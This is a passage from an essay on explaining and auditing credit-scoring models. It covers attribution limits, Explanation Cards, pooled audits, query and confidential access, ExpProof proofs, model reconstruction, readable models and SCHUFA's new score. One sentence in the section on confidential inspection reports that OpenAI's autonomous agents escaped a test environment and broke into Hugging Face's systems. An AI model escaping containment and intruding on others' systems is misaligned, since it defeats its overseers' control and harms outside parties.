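These rates describe the worst case, but average performance can be poor too. For the family of curves f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, Bilodeau and colleagues found a setting where the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every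 experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images.

They propose querying the model directly instead. If a share q of the possible trial values would reveal an effect, n random queries find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, 22 queries are enough for a 90% chance. The number rises steeply if several features must change together, to about 20,000 in the researchers' example with ten features. The refused applicant needs only one query, with a different address, to learn whether her postcode affected her score.

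### Similar people may need opposite advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can, for every model, both help people get a better result and give very similar people similar explanations, though both seem reasonable to expect. Their result also covers counterfactuals, because the difference between the suggested record and the real one is a kind of attribution.

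Suppose a lender approves loans of up to 24 months or at least 48 months and refuses those in between, and applicants can change the length by up to 15 months. Refused applicants who asked for less than 33 months can succeed only by shortening the loan, and those who asked for more than 39 months only by lengthening it. Between 33 and 39 months, both changes work. If the explanation varies smoothly with the length requested, it must pass through zero somewhere in this range as it switches from "shorter" to "longer". At that point it recommends no change, although the applicant could get the loan by either shortening or lengthening it.

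Fokkema and colleagues make the same argument with the function f(x) = x², so the conflict does not require a complicated model. They expect it in most models beyond the simplest. The conflict does not arise when the set of approved records has no gaps or dents, because each refused applicant then has a single closest approved record, which moves smoothly as her own record changes. Linear models meet this condition.

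When the two aims conflict, they would put useful advice first, which seems right for a refusal letter. They also suggest giving people all the options, so the lender in the example could tell everyone between 33 and 39 months that either 24 or 48 months would work. This is another reason to send the refused applicant both of her pairs of changes.

A related conflict affects rankings of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. Suppose again that the lender records each applicant's nearest branch, which matches area Z perfectly. One round of training may produce a model that uses the area, and another an equally accurate model that uses the branch. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each model. A letter that gives "nearest branch"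 as the main reason is therefore evidence about the lender's current model, and may be wrong after the next update.

### How far the theorems reach

These theorems concern what a reader can safely conclude if she knows only that the model belongs to a very large class. They do not show that any particular letter is wrong. The proofs use models that nobody would build on purpose, such as trees with a separate tiny leaf for every person in a sample, whereas lenders usually limit the depth of their trees. The proofs also assume that features vary continuously, but many items in a credit file take only a few values.

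However, an applicant does not know how deep the lender's trees are unless the lender tells her. A depth limit also guarantees only that an explanation carries some information, and Günther and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how much. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are the best evidence that the problem occurs in practice, because they used ordinary trained networks. The experiments also suggest that simple models of tabular data are easier to explain, at least with LIME or plain gradients.

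People who use these methods at work are more positive. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 26 had found explanation methods moderately or significantly helpful. But 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. More than half had wanted to debug a model, while only three had used explanations to comply with regulations. Developers who misread an explanation of their model can query the model again, but someone refused a loan usually cannot.

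One objection is that an explanation only has to account for a single decision, not reveal the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the common methods all examine how the model treats other records, so their results must depend on those records. The objection still partly holds for exact statements. "We refuse anyone with a recorded default" tells the applicant that she cannot get this loan while the default is on her record, however complicated the rest of the model is. But the objection fails when she suspects redlining, because that depends on how the lender treats other people.

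Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are hardly suitable for audits or for the EU's AI Act unless the provider adds information. Their conclusion is persuasive for SHAP values or a single counterfactual from a complex model. Their results are more favourable to rules without exceptions and to counterfactuals guaranteed to be the closest, although a provider may find it very hard to establish either for a model with hundreds of features.

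### Explanation Cards

The additional information can be a region in which the explanation stays valid. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that providers state this region in plain language, along with the conclusions people should not draw.

Suppose a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account learns that she would have got a loan with $14,000, and plans to save the difference over two years. She is assuming that having more than $14,000 would not hurt, that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and perhaps that similar applicants would receive the same advice. People tend to make these assumptions, but none of them follows from the counterfactual. The researchers show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for which all three fail.

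Their example of a card uses South German Credit, a corrected version of the German Credit data, and a decision tree as the model. The card has four parts:

1. The system refused the applicant because she has no savings. She should open a savings account and build up 100 Deutschmarks.
2. This advice stays valid if she saves more than that, as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
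3. Other changes, such as a new job or more dependants, may alter the decision, so a new application could fail.
4. The system also refuses similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. The same advice applies to them.

The second part comes directly from the tree. The researchers used the program DiCE to find a counterfactual, then found the leaf it falls into. Every question on the way to that leaf sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form a box in which the tree approves everyone. For the fourth part, they took the box for the applicant's own leaf and kept only the records that the suggested change would move into the approved box.

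Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either of these regions is informative, even if the model could be any continuous function. A counterfactual without a region is not informative. A promise that further savings will not hurt is also not enough by itself, because it covers only a single line of records, and a random sample will almost never include a record on that line.

The card is much more useful than a bare counterfactual, but it has gaps. It does not make clear whether a 26-year-old who needs a year to save the money can still rely on the advice. The warning about jobs and dependants does not specify which changes would do harm. The researchers have not yet tested with users whether cards prevent misunderstandings. The region is also easy to find in a tree, but for other models the provider may have to search for one and may find only a tiny region, although the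 card would at least show how small it is.

They also designed a SHAP card for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. It plots the SHAP values for age among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and adds two lines that show how far the prediction can move when only age changes. In one case the SHAP values rose with age although the patient's predicted risk fell. The two lines were far apart there, a sign that the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of getting older.

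Writing a card for the refused loan applicant takes even more care. If the first lender based it on the income counterfactual, the card could contain the first three statements in this table.

| Statement on the card | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| You would get the loan with a regular income and no default | True | True |
| This holds at any address | True | True |
| The same advice works for everyone with a default and no regular income | True | True |
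| With no default but still no regular income, you would get the loan only outside area Z | True | False |

The first three statements follow the published format and are true of both lenders, so the card, like the original letter, would not reveal the postcode rule. It could even mislead her. The South German Credit card includes the statement that housing makes no difference, and the same wording here would be "your address makes no difference". That is correct for people with a regular income and no default, but she lost 30 points because of her address.

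The lender should therefore include the fourth statement, or at least warn her not to conclude from the card that her address had no effect on her score.

The lender writes the card, so the applicant still has to trust it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, examined whether people could expose invented explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they received. With many features, this can take a very large number of cases, depending on how local the explanations are. A region that covers many applicants is easier to check, because a single refusal inside a region where the lender promised approval would prove the card wrong.

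## Letting others check an explanation while the model stays secret

If an applicant who has been refused a loan suspects redlining, she wants to know whether her postcode affected the decision. The lender would rather send her an explanation that gives her nothing to use in court. Because the lender writes the explanation, somebody else needs to check it, but the lender will usually want to keep its formula secret during the check.

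Applicants can pool their letters, an auditor can query the model, an expert can inspect it in confidence, or the lender can attach a cryptographic proof. The letter about the default would pass a check of the pooled letters and could come with a valid proof, but an auditor or an expert could find that it left out the postcode.

### The provider makes the choices

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative contexts, in which both parties want the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones, in which they do not. The context is cooperative between a company that makes skin cancer detection software and the doctors who use it, and adversarial between a bank and an applicant who may sue it.

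They argue that the provider has too much freedom in a dispute. It picks the method, the settings and the comparison data, and in the refused applicant's case such choices can remove the postcode from her letter. It also picks the model. On a set of diabetes records, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On German Credit, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactuals. For a typical person, fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another, about equally accurate model. An examiner could hardly object to a lender's choice between two such models, although it changes the reasons people receive.

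Nothing determines which explanation is right. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to sorting data into clusters, where several groupings can be reasonable and none is the correct one. Tests can rule out a method that ignores the model, but they cannot show which of two reasonable methods is more correct. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately make explanation tools give misleading results, but a lender doesn't need to do this, because it can pick the published method that suits it.

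The claim that no true reason exists is too strong for the small credit model, where the 30-point deduction is a fact. It is more convincing for a model with hundreds of trees, but even there some statements are either true or false, such as "you would have got the loan with no default and a different address". The lender's freedom lies mainly in choosing which true statements to send, so a remedy has to limit that choice.

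In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou propose such limits. They want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, with input from the people affected, and independent auditors to check the results. Until then, the law should require providers to disclose their method and settings. If the lender had to write "LIME, equal weights, one feature reported", an expert would know that the letter might leave something out. An agreed method would also stop the lender from switching between methods. But a badly chosen standard could do more harm than a single lender. If it set the baseline from the applicant's own area, it would hide the postcode rule at every lender that had one.

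Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner must be able to query the model to check that explanations match it, and that once she can, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. This is good advice for investigating redlining, but the letter still matters because the law requires the lender to give accurate reasons, and a lender can breach that duty even if its model is fair.

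People trust human experts who give reasons partly because an expert who stays in the conversation has something to lose if a reason turns out to be false. A lender has less to lose, because a refused applicant usually gets one letter and never deals with the lender again. The lender would have more to lose if a regulator examined a sample of letters every year.

### Pooling decisions and explanations

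Suppose applicants send their letters to a consumer group. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many letters the group would need to check whether the explanations match the model f.

They treat each explanation as a region R around a person and a simple rule g that is supposed to give the same decisions as the model f inside that region. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who satisfies the if-then rule, and g gives all of them the same decision. For LIME, the region is the person's neighbourhood, and g is the linear fit. Shapley values don't fit this scheme because they include neither a region nor a rule for deciding cases.

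The group receives the records, decisions and explanations of n randomly chosen people and cannot submit files of its own. The error of one explanation is its local loss:

L(x) = share of people in R whose decision differs from the one g predicts

The group picks a tolerance γ and estimates the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. If the lender had made up its explanations, this share would probably be high.

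To check one explanation, the group needs other people from the same region. The number of cases therefore depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditor can get reliable results in every case with far fewer than about 1/λ cases. They also describe a procedure that works, which checks the explanations in one half of the data against the decisions in the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs

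n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the tolerance, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share. Halving the size of the regions doubles the second term.

The rule "we refuse anyone with a recorded default" is easy to check. In the original mix of applicants, 10% have a recorded default, so a random sample of 100 would include about ten of them. If any of those applicants were approved, the rule would be false.

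The region an explanation covers can become tiny when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine people spread over three nested spheres in d dimensions, one for each feature. The model gives people on the middle sphere one decision and everyone else the other. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear rule in a round region either gets at least a sixth of the region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. Larger regions include too much of the curve for a linear rule to fit well. With three features the limit is one person in nine, but with 20 features, as in the German Credit dataset, it is one in about 1.2 billion.

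This example is artificial, and real credit records may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that people can audit anchors for tabular data with few features. For complex models with many features, they conclude that a collective of users can never audit explanations, and they call for a third-party auditor with more access.

An explanation can also pass the check and still be untrustworthy. The letter about the default would pass, because its statement is true of everyone in the region. The group would learn more from the pooled decisions. If income, defaults and address are independent, 100 random applicants would include four or five people in area Z with no regular income and no default, all refused, and 13 or 14 similar people from outside the area, all approved. If the group compared these two sets, it would find the postcode rule without reading any explanations.

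The calculation assumes a random sample, but most people who write to a consumer group were refused. The group should also recruit people who got the loan, because without approved applicants from outside area Z it has nobody to compare with.

### Queries or full access

An auditor who can query the model can submit as many files as she likes from any region, however few people fall in it, so she doesn't have to wait for real cases.

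Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe several levels of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs.
- **Grey-box:** she also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as intermediate values.
- **White-box:** she sees everything inside the model, including all its weights.
- **Outside-the-box:** she sees material about how the provider built and uses the model, such as documentation, code, training data and internal test results.

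For the small credit model, black-box access gives the table of eight scores and white-box access gives the formula. Only outside-the-box access would show the repayment records behind the 30-point deduction.

Casper and colleagues think queries alone are too weak for an audit. A large model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. They also say that explanations computed from queries often fail to identify which parts of the input caused the output.

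In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) are more positive about queries, which they consider the minimum access every auditor should have. Queries leave the formula and the data with the company. The same test works on different models and still works after an update, and an auditor can run it before anyone uses the system. Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, but they think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

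They suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The law would specify a presumption, for example that a lender's decisions do not depend on address, and how often an audit may wrongly reject it. Auditors could then calculate what evidence they need, and ask for more access only if queries cannot provide it. This order makes sense for the refused applicant's case, since a few queries are enough to show that her address lowered her score.

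*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested how many queries an auditor needs to detect a gap in approval rates between groups. For one model, the average was 2,349 when the auditor saw only decisions, and 708 when she saw logits, the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a gap in scores is only a proxy for a gap in decisions. Still, disclosing scores reveals much less about a lender's model than disclosing its formula, and it could save the auditor most of the queries.

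Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained auditing programs with different amounts of access, queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to the inner layers was decisive for a second task, detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. The researchers built small models for both tasks, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a bank's system. But the results suggest that an auditor can learn a lot from queries if the lender answers them honestly, and that an auditor who doubts the answers needs more access to the model.

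Published code may also reveal less than it seems to. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social network from outside with only part of its code. It lists the points where going further would have required undisclosed settings or a conversation with the engineers. A lender could similarly publish the program "60 − a·D − b·(1 − I)·Z" and keep the values of a and b secret. Readers would see that the program takes in the postcode, but not whether the postcode affects the result, because b could be 30 or zero.

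*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. Even an auditor who has the formula should therefore read the letters that applicants received.

### Inspection by an expert in confidence

An expert can examine the model for a court or authority that has to weigh a trade secret, without the applicant or the public seeing the formula.

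Casper and colleagues describe safeguards that would make this acceptable to a company. The expert can work through an interface that runs her tests on the real model but does not let her copy its weights. In one version, she writes her tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. Alternatively, she can work in a secure room at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 experts inspect nuclear facilities on site. Non-disclosure terms and rules on conflicts of interest, both standard in financial auditing, add legal protection. Casper and colleagues note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

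The expert's report doesn't have to contain the formula. For the refused applicant, the expert could write that the model uses her income, default and address, that income and address together counted against her more than the default did, and that the letter mentioned neither income nor address. She could take the report to court without learning the number 30.

Confidential inspection can fail if the company sets the terms. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

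An expert who examined the small credit model on such terms might be allowed to check only whether a default is enough for a refusal. She would truthfully answer yes, and the lender could present the letter as independently verified. The expert therefore needs to choose her own questions and examine the version of the model in use on the day of the refusal. Her report should also state what access she had, since readers need to know this to judge the result.

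Bordt and colleagues stress that even full access does not produce a single correct explanation. With this access, an expert can check that the lender ran its method properly and see what other settings would have produced. Doing this for a system built by a large team may take more staff than any examiner has.

### Proving an explanation without showing the model

Cryptography offers a check that doesn't depend on an expert. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) try to answer part of the objection by Bordt and colleagues. A provider that keeps its model secret could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change the settings from one applicant to the next, and the ExpProof system would expose this.

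It combines two tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the lender publishes a short string computed from its weights, which reveals nothing about them but fits no other set of weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The procedure has five steps:

1. The lender commits to its weights and to a secret random number. It publishes the settings of the explanation method or commits to those too. The model's general structure is public.
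2. The applicant submits her file with a random number of her own.
3. The lender's software combines the two random numbers and uses the result to generate altered copies of her file. Neither side can steer which copies come out.
4. The software runs the committed model on the copies, fits LIME's linear model and produces the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the public commitment.

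Proofs of this kind are slow to produce, so ExpProof only checks that the lender's fit is close enough to LIME's best fit, rather than solving for the best fit inside the proof. The lender supplies extra values from which the proof computes a lower bound on the best fit's error. If the error of the lender's fit is within ε of this bound, it is also within ε of the best fit's error.

The researchers tested ExpProof on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, using 300 altered copies of each person's data. For neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce on a server with 64 processors and at most about 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. A second version first searches for the nearest person with a different decision and runs LIME there, which avoids explanations based only on people who get the same result. Its proofs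 took 4.85 minutes to produce.

Those requirements would be acceptable for a loan decision, but the models were small. The networks had two layers of 16 units and the forests had five or six trees, so the results do not show that the method is practical for forests of several hundred trees.

A reason can also be misleading even when its proof is valid. Suppose the lender commits to the small credit model and to a version of LIME that gives equal weight to all eight kinds of applicant and reports one feature. This method reports the default. A valid proof assures the applicant that the lender computed this reason correctly, but the reason is still misleading.

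Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof does not ensure that an explanation is faithful or stable. It also cannot detect whether a provider trained its model to produce harmless-looking explanations of biased decisions. Ruling that out would require a proof about the training, and other researchers are working on such proofs. There are also proofs that a secret model meets a particular definition of fairness, and a lender would have to supply one of those as well.

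ExpProof would be most useful together with the standards that Goethals and colleagues want. If a regulator set the method, the baseline and the number of features, the proof would show that the lender had followed the rules for this applicant. Both are needed, because a lender could secretly ignore the standards if it didn't have to prove compliance, or prove that it had followed a bad method if no standard ruled that method out. The lender should also publish its commitment in one place instead of sending each applicant her own, because the commitment has to be the same for everyone.

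Later systems attribute a model's behaviour to its training records instead of the applicant's features. *ZK-Value* (2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs for Shapley values of training records. Its developers also tried a general-purpose proof system, which completed no proofs on their smallest dataset, so these proofs still need specially designed methods. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) lets a third party check such attributions by retraining the model a number of times that does not grow with the size of the dataset. Methods like these might one day help show which old loans produced the 30-point deduction, but a checker who has to retrain the model needs far more access than an applicant has.

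### What explanations reveal about the model

ExpProof guarantees that the proof reveals nothing more about the weights than the decision and the explanation already do. That may be quite a lot. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed how much a model's gradient (its slope at one record) gives away. For a linear model,

f(x) = w·x, so the gradient is w

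A single gradient therefore reveals all the weights, and an attribution can too. For example, a lender might deduct 20 points for a default, 15 for having no regular income and 15 for living in area Z. An applicant with all three would learn the whole points table from a full attribution that compared them with a person who had none.

Milli and colleagues extended this to networks with one hidden layer of h units. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region. When the gradient changes between two neighbouring points, the difference gives the weights of one hidden unit, apart from the sign. Finding such a change for each unit and then solving a set of linear equations recovers a network that behaves identically. This takes on the order of h·log h queries, however many input features the network has. If the service returns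 only outputs, the number of queries also grows with the number of features.

The small credit model is even easier to reconstruct, even without an explanation. If eight applicants, one of each kind, compare their scores, they learn the score the model gives to every kind of applicant. Comparing only decisions would show them who gets a loan, but not how many points each factor takes off.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies that used explanations to copy models or uncover private data. In one study, someone used 1,000 queries and counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of census records.

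But such figures do not show how much the explanations contributed. Oksuz and colleagues argue that an attacker with explanations should be compared with the same attacker without them, and many studies changed other things at the same time. In one of the cleaner comparisons, on four sets of images, explanations improved the attacker's copy of the model by up to about 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the set. Refusing to explain does not remove the danger, because an attacker can calculate explanations from the model's predictions.

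Explanations can also leak personal data. Nine of the studies tried to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data, for example from the distance between that record and its counterfactual. Four tried to reconstruct private information. In one, the attacker used their own queries to learn how Shapley values relate to the inputs, then inferred another customer's details from that customer's explanation. A detailed refusal letter is therefore sensitive, which is a reason to deliver it securely but not to withhold it from the person it describes. Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that was always unsafe and no defence that always worked.

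### When secrecy is a sound reason

Milli and colleagues accept the usual reasons for keeping a model secret: competition, gaming and the leakage of training data. Each reason's strength depends on who is asking for information and how much they would receive.

The competitive reason for secrecy is sound for an online service that answers unlimited queries with detailed explanations, because a rival could use the service to copy the model. It is much weaker for a single letter to one applicant about a model with hundreds of features. A lender can limit the number of queries and still answer each applicant properly.

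In the small credit model, the address is the main input that applicants could game. An applicant cannot easily erase a recorded default, and the lender can ask for proof of income, but someone with no regular income and no default could give a relative's address outside area Z and go from 30 points to 60. That gives the lender a reason to keep the postcode rule secret. But this rule also most needs outside scrutiny, so the lender should let an auditor or an expert examine it even if the rule is not published.

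A few weights fitted to thousands of borrowers' records would normally reveal very little about any one borrower, so privacy is a poor reason for withholding them. A model with many features and few training records could reveal more, and its provider should be able to show that it has tested for this.

These reasons do not normally justify refusing an independent expert who is bound to confidentiality and works on the provider's premises. If a lender refuses even that, or gives the same reason to an applicant, a regulator and a court, secrecy is probably a pretext. The same is true if the lender claims to protect something people can already work out from its decisions.

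The table compares the ways of checking, with the result each would give for the letter "You have a recorded default."

| Way of checking | Who sees what | What it verifies | What stays unknown | Result for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled explanations | Applicants see one another's records, decisions and letters | Whether explanations that cover many people match the decisions | Whether a true explanation leaves something out; anything about rare kinds of applicant | Passes |
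| Queries | An auditor sees decisions or scores for files she chooses | The effect of every change she tests | Combinations she did not try; why the deductions exist; whether the lender answered with its real model | Fails if she changes the address and sees scores |
| Confidential inspection | An expert sees the formula and, if the terms allow, the training data; the applicant sees only a report | Whether the letter matches the formula; with the data, whether past repayments support it | To the applicant, whatever the report omits | Fails, unless the lender restricts the questions |
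| Cryptographic proof | The applicant sees the decision, explanation, proof and commitment, but not the weights | That the committed model and method produced the decision and the explanation | Whether the model is fair, the method well chosen and the training data sound | Passes, if the committed method reports one feature |

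## Using or publishing a model that people can read

A lender could avoid many of these checks by using a model that people can read and publishing it. It needs to do both, because applicants gain little from a readable model that the lender does not publish. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that banks tend to choose simple models that are accurate enough, but mainly so that their own staff can improve them.

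The lender in the running example could replace its formula with a points table:

Score = 70 − 25·D − 15·(1 − I) − 15·Z

The pass mark is still 50, and all eight kinds of applicant get the same decision as before. Each feature now has its own deduction, so nobody has to work out how to divide 30 points between income and area. The refused applicant scores 15 and can see that she lost 15 points because of her address, but she still can't see why her address lowers her score.

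### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, the provider could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which ones.

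Like Leonelli's similar complaint, this argument works against approximations but not against exact statements about part of a model.

Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. For many datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and she reasoned that such a large set probably includes a simple one. Her main example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

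- Predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three earlier offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial tool. A readable model can still be unfair. The first rule, for example, counts a young man's sex and age against him even if he has no earlier offences. But a defendant's lawyer can see that rule and object to it.

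Rudin proposed that nobody should use an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone selling an unreadable model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. Even this would help a regulator, who could ask a lender for the comparison without first deciding which model is best.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

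For tables of data such as credit files, a readable model is usually almost as accurate as an unreadable one. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO invited researchers to build an unreadable model of home-equity loans and then explain it. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin later wrote that Rudin's team had found less than one percentage point of difference in accuracy between a deep neural network and classical linear methods. The team entered a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one.

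Newer readable models do better than plain linear ones. A generalised additive model fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so the effect of age, for example, can rise and then fall. Microsoft's explainable boosting machine also adds terms for selected pairs of features, so it could show the lender's deduction for living in area Z without a regular income as a single item.

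The documentation of InterpretML, Microsoft's software for these models, compares them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In predicting high incomes from census records, the boosting machine scored 0.928, XGBoost (an unreadable model made of many decision trees) scored 0.927 and logistic regression scored 0.907. In detecting credit card fraud, the boosting machine and XGBoost both scored 0.981, and logistic regression scored 0.979.

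Microsoft has an interest in these results, but a broader comparison reached a similar conclusion. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods in 68,500 model runs on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Some of these researchers develop additive models themselves.

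An average over public datasets doesn't show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using a readable model. If the lender decides a million applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy is 10,000 decisions. Models that researchers call interpretable also vary a lot in how easy they are to read. Anyone can add up a 12-line points table, but a model with 40 curves and a dozen pair terms takes a specialist to read. A lender that claims it needs an unreadable model should therefore show how accurate both kinds of readable model are on its own data.

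### Text, images and language models

Readable models compete much less well on text and images. On a standard collection of film reviews, Sida Wang and Christopher Manning classified about 91% correctly in 2012 using weighted counts of words and word pairs. The neural network XLNet reached about 96% in 2019, making fewer than half as many errors. Even the older method used far too many weights for anyone to read through. The gap is wider for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a readable rule has no sensible features to start from.

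Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that explain a result by showing similar parts of training images, such as another bird's wing. This is more informative than a highlighted outline. But a neural network still computes which parts are similar, and a person can't follow that step.

Leonelli accepts that a decision tree cannot replace a language model, and proposes dividing the work. The language model reads the documents and suggests values for a fixed list of facts. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, then does the reasoning. For a benefit claim, the network would always include employment status, income, residency and contribution record. If the suggested values contradict each other, the network sends the question back to the language model. Experts specify the network in advance, and claimants can challenge a particular part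 of it.

Leonelli describes the translation from text into the network's variables as unsolved, and a mistake there could do the most harm. A lender could use a simpler version of the same division by having a language model read payslips and using the points table to make the decision. If the language model misreads a payslip, the points will be based on the wrong income, so the applicant needs to see the recorded income as well as the points.

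### SCHUFA replaces more than 250 criteria with 12

SCHUFA is the German credit agency whose court cases shaped the European rules on explanation. On 17 March 2026, it introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. Critics had long called its previous score a black box (ntv, *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*, 2026).

Accounts of SCHUFA's old system count its criteria differently. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt?* (Blasek, 2025) gives more than 250 for six industry scores, while *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) gives about 100. People could do little with the results. In Blasek's example, one person had a general score of 99.62%, a score of 9955 for banks and 9988 for mail-order companies, but no list of the items and weights behind them. SCHUFA described the inputs only in general terms, stating for instance that the number, type and duration of payment defaults "can be included".

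The new score has 12 criteria. SCHUFA gives each one a number of points and adds them up, for a total between 100 and 999. It has published the points for individual criteria, and Expatica, a sponsored guide for people moving to Germany, lists the ranges for all 12. The table applies them to an invented tenant.

| Criterion | Possible points | The tenant's situation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
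| Oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Oldest credit card | 0–81 | Five years | 59 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Eleven years | 63 |
| Most recent credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
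| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Real estate loan | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **798** |

A score of 776 or more counts as "outstanding". According to mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, about 62% of people are in this class. If the tenant moves house, her points for her address drop to zero and her score falls to 735, which is "good". If she then opens a current account at a new bank more than 28 days after her last inquiry, she loses another 38 points. Her score of 697 is "acceptable", two classes below where she started, although she has paid every bill.

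The calculation has one major exception. SCHUFA gives no score to anyone with an unpaid default, and tells the company asking only that a default exists. Once the person has paid, they get 100 points for the criterion, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two.

Because the points are public, outsiders can check some of SCHUFA's statements. The company puts the weight of inquiries at around 20%, down from 40% in the old bank score. The two criteria for inquiries are worth up to 216 of 999 points, or 21.6%, so the new figure is right, but outsiders cannot check the old one in the same way.

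Outsiders can also find oddities. Someone with no bank contract gets 18 points, but someone whose first contract is a year old gets 12. SCHUFA explains that a person without an account can't overdraw it. Blasek points out that three inquiries about accounts or cards within 28 days count as one and leave 82 points, while three spread over three months leave none.

The change is also relevant to the accuracy question, because SCHUFA cut its criteria by more than nine-tenths if the higher count is right. The law firm PwC Legal reports SCHUFA's position that the score still predicts well and that tests by SCHUFA's business customers confirmed this. Without published figures for both scores, the claim is weak evidence for Rudin's view.

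### Complaints from March to May 2026

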